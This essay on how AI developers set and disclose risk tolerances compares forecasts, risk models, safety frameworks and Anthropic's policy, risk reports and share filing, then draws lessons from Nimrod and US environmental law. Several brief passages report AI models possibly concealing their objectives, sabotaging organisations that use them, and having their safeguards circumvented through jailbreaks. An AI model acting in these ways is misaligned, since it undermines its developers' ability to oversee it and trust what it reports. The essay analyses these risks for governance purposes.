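Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an uplift study in 2025 that gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically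 significant.

The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions, with a median of 40%. The superforecasters predicted 16%. This was one trial with small groups of forecasters, so it doesn't prove that superforecasters are generally better at such predictions. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and far more capable ones are available now. But if experts can be wrong by a factor of five or more about something a trial can measure within weeks, a developer should not put much weight on a figure like 1 in 1,000.

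Experts have also erred in the other direction. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. People seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory.

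That survey also asked about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% for 2028, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute describes these measures as nearly cancelling out the increase. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points would still be too large in the worked example, because it is ten times the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 for all of society.

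A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. When Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The fifteen forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately also disagreed, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%. The forecasts came much closer together after participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, perhaps because they had learned something, or partly because people don't like to stand out.

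Similar disagreements had already appeared in a 2022 forecasting tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the median biorisk expert gave 1%.

Righetti's report goes furthest in turning test results into a yearly risk, but it covers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It estimates deaths by multiplying the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and other factors. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza, and also helps them plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for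 the higher death figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Estimates from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report had a median of 8,000 deaths and a similarly wide range.

In the worked example, each of the four invented pathways has a budget of 0.0025% a year across all five developers. With Righetti's estimated increase of 0.85 percentage points, the safeguards would have to stop all but about 1 in 340 of the added attacks. This is close to the invented figure of 1 in 400 only by coincidence, and the range around Righetti's estimate is wide enough that the real requirement could be many times looser or stricter. Most of that range would still require strong safeguards, so an unprotected model with those abilities would probably break the limit. But the estimate is too uncertain to determine whether the developer should run 120 trials or 12,000.

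Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for several developers from a similar formula, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. They concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support any number. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but they describe their inputs as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

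Cyberattacks should be an easier case because there are so many of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method developed by SaferAI, where Campos and most of his colleagues work. Researchers choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang holding a small company's data to ransom, and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage. They estimate these factors for a world without AI. They then pick benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty as key risk indicators, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given level. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

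The method catches some mistakes. When the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, he objected to all three. But the test involved one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, for which there is some historical record.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.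 Because the method multiplies these factors together, the differences compound, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which ones they dispute, and they think the results are already useful for comparing risks and deciding which defences to improve first. That seems right, but a rule that halts development when an estimate exceeds a limit depends on the exact numbers. For now, a developer would have to add a large safety margin or rely on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

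### How total risk can grow while every company keeps to its limit

In the worked example, each developer had a share of a fixed total. Developers often look at marginal risk instead, using rivals' released models as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial designed to help assess the marginal risk of a model called Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using either Beam or a rival's model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it could show which model helped more but not how much either one helped.

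Marginal risk is the right quantity for predicting what difference one release will make. If anyone can already get the same help from Kimi K3, keeping Beam off the market prevents very little harm, and the public loses whatever good Beam would have done. Marginal risk becomes a problem when companies also use it to decide whether the overall situation is acceptable.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that each of the five developers promises that no release will add more than 1 in 200,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. Each developer releases four models a year. If all twenty releases use the full allowance, the yearly chance rises by 1 in 10,000 in the first year, which is all the risk society was willing to tolerate. After three years the increase is 3 in 10,000, even though no company has broken its promise. A percentage limit is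 worse because the increases compound. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by 6.7.

Total risk can grow even if every company reports a marginal risk of zero. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each correctly concludes that its own model adds no risk, because if it were withdrawn, attackers would use the other one. But if both models were withdrawn, the risk would return to its previous level.

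A fixed baseline solves the measurement problem because it doesn't move when a competitor releases something. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use one, comparing the risk with AI to the risk in a world where attackers make little or no use of it. But if rivals have already added all the risk the limit allows, a careful company can't bring the total back within the limit by holding back its own model, and it may reasonably ask why it should be the one to stop. Only someone with authority over all five developers can deal with that. In the meantime, a company could publish both the yearly risk its new model adds, 1 in 200,000, and the yearly risk that models already on the market have added, 3 in 10,000.

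## What have companies said about the AI risk they accept?

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. In a SaferAI study of all twelve, Stelling and colleagues found that none stated a risk tolerance combining a probability with a severity of harm.

### Twelve safety frameworks

The researchers graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, along with the wording it was based on, their reasons and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

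They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the top-scoring competitor on each criterion. It would get 54% overall, but the score varies a good deal between the four parts of a framework.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
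| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including setting a tolerance | 17% | 39% |

A company that wants to write a risk tolerance therefore has few examples to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores could rise so far because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. The lack of mature methods explains poor risk estimates better than it explains missing limits, because a company can set a limit without being able to measure the risk.

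The frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of setting measurable limits. A promise to keep risk acceptable commits a company to very little if it never defines what would be unacceptable. Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which allows the total risk to gradually rise.

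SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which three of them had helped to write, so a score of 18% means that a company is far from SaferAI's own idea of good practice. A framework can also be vaguer or stricter than the company's actual decisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on their judgement than most of the others do, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

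The grades also apply to 2025 versions of these documents, which companies revise often. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned the top score, and it has amended the new one four times since.

### Anthropic's rule for weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers catastrophic risk, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as existential threats. Under its older policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to not training or releasing models without adequate safeguards. It now says it can't make such a promise alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer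 do useful safety research.

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, for example, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its models.

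This standard concerns the chance of harm, so it is closer to a risk threshold than a virology test score is. But Anthropic puts no figure on "significantly". The invented limit in the earlier example let a model raise the chance that a terrorist's attempt succeeds by at most 1 in 400,000. A developer whose model raised it by 1 in 10,000, forty times that limit, could still call the increase insignificant. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whose arguments are good enough.

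Anthropic is much more exact about capabilities. Its models would cross its threshold for automating AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. They would also cross it if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, making training about 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in July and says it has been difficult to define, but outsiders can at least dispute the number it chose.

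A company can make its capability threshold more precise without showing outsiders how much risk it accepts. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make something far more damaging than Covid-19. Since May, the weapons need only be about as damaging as Covid-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. The lower damage level makes the threshold easier to cross, while the requirement to replace specialists makes it harder. Without an estimate of the risk under each version, readers can't tell whether Anthropic now accepts more risk or less.

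Anthropic must explain the risk it accepts instead of keeping it below a set limit. Every three to six months, it must publish a report analysing the residual risk from each threat, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards (Anthropic calls this "absolute risk"). In the report, Anthropic must also assess the overall risk and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

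Anthropic must give more detail if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much this comparison influenced its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

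Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report too.

This partly solves the problem of companies each reporting a tiny marginal risk while the total risk climbs. Anthropic can still use the marginal-risk argument, but it has to do so openly and persuade more people. The strength of this check depends on how the policy is interpreted and who can change it. The policy does not define a "major role", and the responsible scaling officer interprets the policy. The board can also change the policy without the trust's consent, after consulting it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),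 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A more basic problem with weighing risks against benefits is that, unlike a fixed limit, it puts no ceiling on risk. Suppose a company's models cause an expected 100 deaths a year, and the company believes its work on new medicines saves 1,000 people. The models would be acceptable on that reasoning. If the company later decides that its medicines will save 10,000 people, it could accept ten times the risk, and the people who might die in an attack needn't be the ones who get the medicines. A fixed limit protects them however large the benefits are, though it could also block something that would do far more good than harm. Britain's nuclear rules combine the two approaches, with an upper limit on risk and a duty to weigh the cost of further safety measures.

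Anthropic keeps something closer to a firm limit for two situations. If it has, or will very soon have, a model capable of automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. The danger is probably greatest in the remaining situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, but there Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

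### How Anthropic has justified going ahead

The company applied its new rule for the first time in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It rated four threats.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up dangerous technology or upsets the balance of power | Very low |
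| Small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The reasoning that follows is short. Because the risks are low, Anthropic argues, its continued development and release of models passes a "societal cost-benefit test", since this keeps the company in a position to do a number of beneficial things. (An outside review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research.)

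For each threat, Anthropic asked how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models. It also asked how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. It called this "absolute" risk in the February report, though its policy defines the term slightly differently. The second question is a good one because two developers with equally dangerous models can't each answer it by saying that the other's models already pose the same risk.

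Anthropic lists three kinds of benefit to weigh against the risks. First, it can put extra effort into especially useful applications of AI, and it gives charities discounts of 70–75% on some products. Second, it can develop safety practices, make them cheaper, and show other developers and regulators that they work in a competitive company. Third, it can tell the world about AI's dangers more credibly because it builds some of the most capable models itself.

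Anthropic doesn't put a value on these benefits or say how much risk they would outweigh. That may not matter much while the risks are low, because almost any benefit would then be enough. But the company expects its argument to depend more on the benefits if the risks rise, and it has not said how it would weigh them in that case. It does say it does not think its place among the leading developers is worth keeping "at all costs".

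The closest thing to a stated risk appetite in the February report is a passage on novel biological weapons. Anthropic had filters that blocked dangerous requests about known weapons, but it had not extended them to every use that might help someone design a new one. It wrote that doing so could seriously harm society by obstructing useful research in the life sciences, and it wasn't sure that any way of reducing the risk to "very low" would justify that harm. Anthropic was therefore willing, at least for the time being, to accept a "low" risk of a catastrophe worse than Covid-19, with substantial uncertainty, partly to avoid obstructing biologists. That might well be reasonable, but a biosecurity expert who wanted to dispute it would need to know roughly what probability "low" stands for and how much research the filters would have blocked.

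Anthropic also mentions a risk that none of its four ratings covers, which is that by building powerful models, it may help others build them sooner. Competitors can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Some of those competitors may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic lists reasons why faster progress might be dangerous, such as leaving governments less time to regulate, and reasons why it might be safer, such as keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. It reaches no conclusion and calls the issue a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that the risks are low.

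Anthropic counts the good it does by being at the frontier as a benefit, but sets aside the possible harm from being there because that harm is hard to analyse, though the benefits are hard to analyse too. It is honest about this omission, which still leaves a large gap in the cost-benefit test. If the effect on competitors turned out to be bad, it could easily be larger than the direct risks the report rates one by one.

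Anthropic says in a footnote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally when choosing which threats to study. SaferAI's researchers suspected that developers make such estimates without publishing them, and Anthropic, at least, seems to do so.

### The August 2026 report

Six months later Anthropic again concluded that its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This moved the models closer to failing the test, but readers could not tell how close they were because Anthropic had never said how high a risk would have to be to fail.

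The list of benefits had also changed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the new report, describes a section on the company's restraint in releasing a powerful model called Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for safety legislation and its openness about its own failures. As he reads it, Anthropic argues that all this makes up for its role in pushing AI capabilities forward. He grants that several of the claims have some merit but thinks Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether the benefits are large enough.

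He is right about the conflict of interest, which would exist at any company that judged its own cost-benefit test. Many of these benefits also come from Anthropic behaving better than whichever company would otherwise lead, so they are only as large as that difference, which outsiders have no good way to measure.

The August report does give some probabilities. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic broke the path to a catastrophe from novel biological weapons into three steps. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5–20% per decade. It treated a total of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cited other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

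Multiplying the estimates for the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. Anthropic's totals are exactly ten times those numbers, which suggests it had about ten such groups in mind. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He also thinks Anthropic was wrong to treat 1 in 50 as an upper estimate when it was so unsure of its reasoning.

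Even if the numbers are right, they measure the danger the world faces from such weapons, not how much of it Anthropic's models contribute or how much the company would allow them to contribute. If the models raised the danger by a tenth, they would add a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year at the high end, twenty times the level that Britain's nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for an accident that kills 100 people. At the low end they would add 1 in 2 million a year, a twentieth of that level. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible, and a reader can't tell which of these cases it meant.

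Outsiders can't work out from Anthropic's decisions how much risk it will accept. Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Releasing Model 2 might have exceeded Anthropic's risk limit, but Mowshowitz points out that the model could be too specialised for the public to want, or that Anthropic might be worried about competitors learning from it. If Anthropic had published a limit and its risk estimate for Model 2, people could have told whether it withheld the model for safety or commercial reasons.

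### Warnings to investors

In October 2026 Anthropic described the dangers of its models to prospective investors when it filed to sell shares to the public. The section on risk factors takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warned that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behavior could damage that work or the training of later models. It also said that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline because they have become better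 at concealing their objectives. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also admitted its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them.

The August risk report used the word "low", but the filing might have frightened someone who read it alone. The two documents don't contradict each other, because a filing can list a risk factor without giving its probability. Companies have good reason to include even remote risks, since investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company left out.

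For the same reason, a warning doesn't commit the company to anything. If Anthropic released a model ten times as dangerous as its current ones, all the warnings quoted above would still be true. A limit is useful because the company can break it. For example, Anthropic could have told investors that it would withdraw any product it estimated to have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Investors could then have asked how close the current products were to that limit, and everyone else could have held the company to it.

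Mowshowitz notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In the key passage, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about such risks, without giving its own view of how likely they are. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

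If so, the filing is incomplete even for investors. A developer that would give up a year's revenue to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe is a very different investment from one that would not. Shareholders have a financial interest in knowing which kind they are buying, and that alone would be reason to include a stated risk appetite in the filing, regardless of any benefit to the public.

One of the warnings bears directly on the public. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, a catastrophic AI incident might do so much harm that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover it. The filing presents this as a danger to the company's finances, but it also describes an externality, because victims would probably go uncompensated for much of their loss.

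Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for saying little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Anthropic could reply that its risk reports already cover harm to the public, and they do so in more depth than most companies would attempt. A second prospectus could still add how much risk the company is asking the public to bear and the most it would ask them to bear.

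### Companies that use AI

Most large companies buy AI models from a developer or build small ones for their own use. They can still harm people with these models, for example by wrongly refusing loans or leaking medical records. A company that builds a product on a developer's model may also take on some of the developer's risks.

Many companies disclose very little. Saeri and colleagues coded what 200 of the largest companies had disclosed about AI risk and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Some of these may have assessed the risk and judged it too small for investors to care about, while others may never have looked. But it is hard to believe that nearly a third of the top 100 have no AI risk worth disclosing.

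The AI Risk Observatory studied a much larger group, reading 9,821 annual reports from British companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, or about one in ten of those that mentioned it. Counting mentions alone would therefore greatly overstate how much companies disclose.

A company can discuss an AI risk in detail without saying how much of that risk it will accept. For example, an insurer that uses a model to sort claims might write in its annual report that "AI may expose us to new operational and reputational risks", which is true of almost any company. It could more helpfully explain that the model sometimes rejects valid claims and that staff recheck a sample of rejections every week. Customers could not learn from either statement how many wrongly rejected claims the insurer will tolerate. To disclose that, the insurer would have to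 add a limit, such as "we will switch the model off if it rejects more than 1 in 200 valid claims".

Frontier developers can fairly say that they have almost no data on the catastrophes they are trying to prevent, but the insurer's errors are small and frequent enough to measure. If it rechecks 2,000 valid claims a month and finds that the model rejected 30 of them, it learns within weeks that the error rate is 1 in 67, about three times the limit. Banks are in an even better position to publish limits like this, because their supervisors already expect them to have a risk appetite statement. A bank that uses AI to approve loans could add a limit on wrongful refusals to that statement and publish it.

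## Why can a company assess a risk and carry on as before?

A company can assess a risk and carry on as before because acting on the assessment takes further steps. An insurer might find that its claims model rejects 1 in 67 valid claims, when its limit is 1 in 200. To find this, someone had to notice that the model might reject valid claims, estimate how often it did, and compare the estimate with the limit. To stop it, a manager has to decide to switch the model off, an engineer has to do it, and someone should check a week later that it is still off. If any of these people fails to act, customers could go on losing money the insurer owes them, however good the estimate was.

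A risk assessment can fail to lead to action at any of these points. The best records of how this happens come from outside AI, because courts and official inquiries have spent years examining the files of older industries and public bodies.

### Assessing a risk after the decision

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument that the aircraft's hazards were under control. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

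Work on the safety case started in 2001, more than thirty years after XV230 entered service. By then, hardly anyone involved was asking whether the aircraft should fly. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, and that assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

A long record of safe flying is only weak evidence that an aircraft is safe from a rare kind of accident. Thirty years without such an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that its yearly chance across the fleet was below about 1 in 10. Even that assumes conditions had stayed the same, but the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s.

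A late assessment is also awkward for the people who write it, because a bad result means redesigning or scrapping something that already exists. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, uses the term "apologetic safety case" for one that avoids uncomfortable truths so that developers don't have to face a redesign they can't afford (cited in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

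### No limit to compare with

An assessment can be completed before a decision is made and still not constrain it. In 1978, a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The National Environmental Policy Act required the US Forest Service to study the environmental effects before deciding whether to issue a permit. Its study ran to almost 150 pages and 12 appendices, and compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. The agency predicted that 31 of the 75 species it examined would decline within a decade of development, but it still decided to issue a permit.

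Four organisations sued the Forest Service, and a federal appeals court agreed that the law required the agency to reduce the harm as well as study it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it expected the valley to lose 15%, 50% or 100% of its mule deer.

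So no finding about the deer would have required the agency to refuse the resort under that law. Other laws do set limits, such as the Endangered Species Act, which the Court cited. It requires federal agencies to make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of an endangered or threatened species. If the deer had belonged to such a species, the same findings could have stopped the resort.

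The Supreme Court confirmed its reading in a 2025 case about a Utah railway. E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's description of the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*, a lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the agency had not examined all the foreseeable effects. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to study upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place.

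Opponents of a project can therefore still go to court, but only to challenge the study. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a commentary hostile to how courts had used the law, complains that some lower courts had turned the duty to study into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. If so, it was a poor tool for preventing harm, because a gap in the paperwork could delay a fairly harmless project for years, even though an agency could go ahead with a terribly damaging one if it had documented the damage thoroughly.

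Like the Forest Service, a company that assesses its own risks can carry on as before unless it or a regulator sets a limit. AI safety frameworks that promise only to "consider" a pause set no such limit. Some companies have an obvious reason to avoid setting one. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, quotes a practitioner who expects the public to react badly if a national railway operator ever said it was willing to accept any safety risk.

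### Limits and estimates that move

The hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was listed in the safety case as H73. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", along with many other hazards. The ministry's Nimrod team later reviewed the outstanding risks and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. The ministry had a scale for judging risks, but its team put H73 in the wrong place on it.

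When the evidence is thin, a company can easily assess a risk and carry on as before. Suppose an AI developer has promised not to add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its safety team estimates that a new model would add 1 in 50,000. The company could improve its safeguards until the risk has halved. It could also raise the limit to 1 in 50,000, or ask the team to reconsider how many terrorists will try to use the model. If the team assumes half as many, the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000, and nobody can prove the new figure wrong.

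An organisation can come to accept more risk without anyone deciding that it should. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave describes how people stopped treating the leaks as a warning, a process known as the normalisation of deviance. Each leak that didn't start a fire made the next one seem more ordinary.

Rules about what an assessment must cover can change too. Until 1986, a US agency that lacked important information about a project's effects had to include a worst-case analysis. The federal council that wrote the rule then replaced it with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. According to the Supreme Court, the worst-case rule had drawn substantial criticism, and the new rule was meant to keep highly speculative harms from distorting decisions. Agencies still had to describe remote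 but severe consequences, so the change may well have been an improvement. But an assessment written in 1987 could look less alarming than one written in 1985 for an equally dangerous project.

### People who gain from going ahead

BAE Systems' predecessor companies had introduced the design flaws that the safety case was supposed to find, so the ministry was paying BAE to look for mistakes in its own work. BAE left 40% of the hazards open. According to Haddon-Cave, at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

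The ministry, as the customer, had its own reasons for not looking too closely. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had taken priority over airworthiness. A coroner had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave thought this unfair, and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

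If he is right, more conscientious staff wouldn't have solved the problem. A manager who has to cut costs by a fifth has little reason to question a thick document that appears to show an old aircraft is safe. An AI executive whose bonus depends on a launch is in a similar position, as is the safety team if the executive can overrule it.

### Promises nobody can carry out

A company can accept an estimate, decide to reduce the risk, and still do nothing effective. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service warned that more traffic and wood smoke would push the valley's air below state standards, even without the resort, unless someone took measures to prevent this. Most of the measures it listed were for others to take. For example, the county might limit wood stoves and make owners control free-ranging dogs that could harm wildlife. After the study, the agencies and the county signed an agreement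 on such measures, but the appeals court found that it offered "no assurance whatsoever" of ever achieving its aims. The Supreme Court replied that the Act did not require that assurance.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some disaster plans "fantasy documents". He studied how companies and governments prepared for events such as a nuclear meltdown, a nuclear attack or a huge oil spill. He concluded that their plans had no chance of succeeding, but served both the organisations and the public as symbols of control. His cases include the plans that corporations wrote for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989.

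Organisations may believe these plans themselves. Clarke and Perrow, writing about the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York State, argue that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and to others. Such plans are often based on little or no experience, and Clarke and Perrow suggest that this is one reason why organisations running high-risk technology fail to learn.

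Clarke chose extreme cases, so we can't use them to estimate how many disaster plans are fantasies. A hospital that evacuates a ward every year for practice, for example, has experience to base its plan on. But his argument fits catastrophic AI risk well, because nobody has much experience of containing a highly capable system that has escaped its developer's control. A fantasy plan does most harm when it helps a company win permission it would otherwise not have got.

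### Checking the paperwork

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

Even a diligent auditor may check the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave says that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard the same about railways. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

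Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thinks the habit of assessing a risk and carrying on as before is built into corporate risk management. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argues that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He criticizes enterprise risk management, in which a company lists the risks to its objectives and designs controls to keep the total risk within its appetite.

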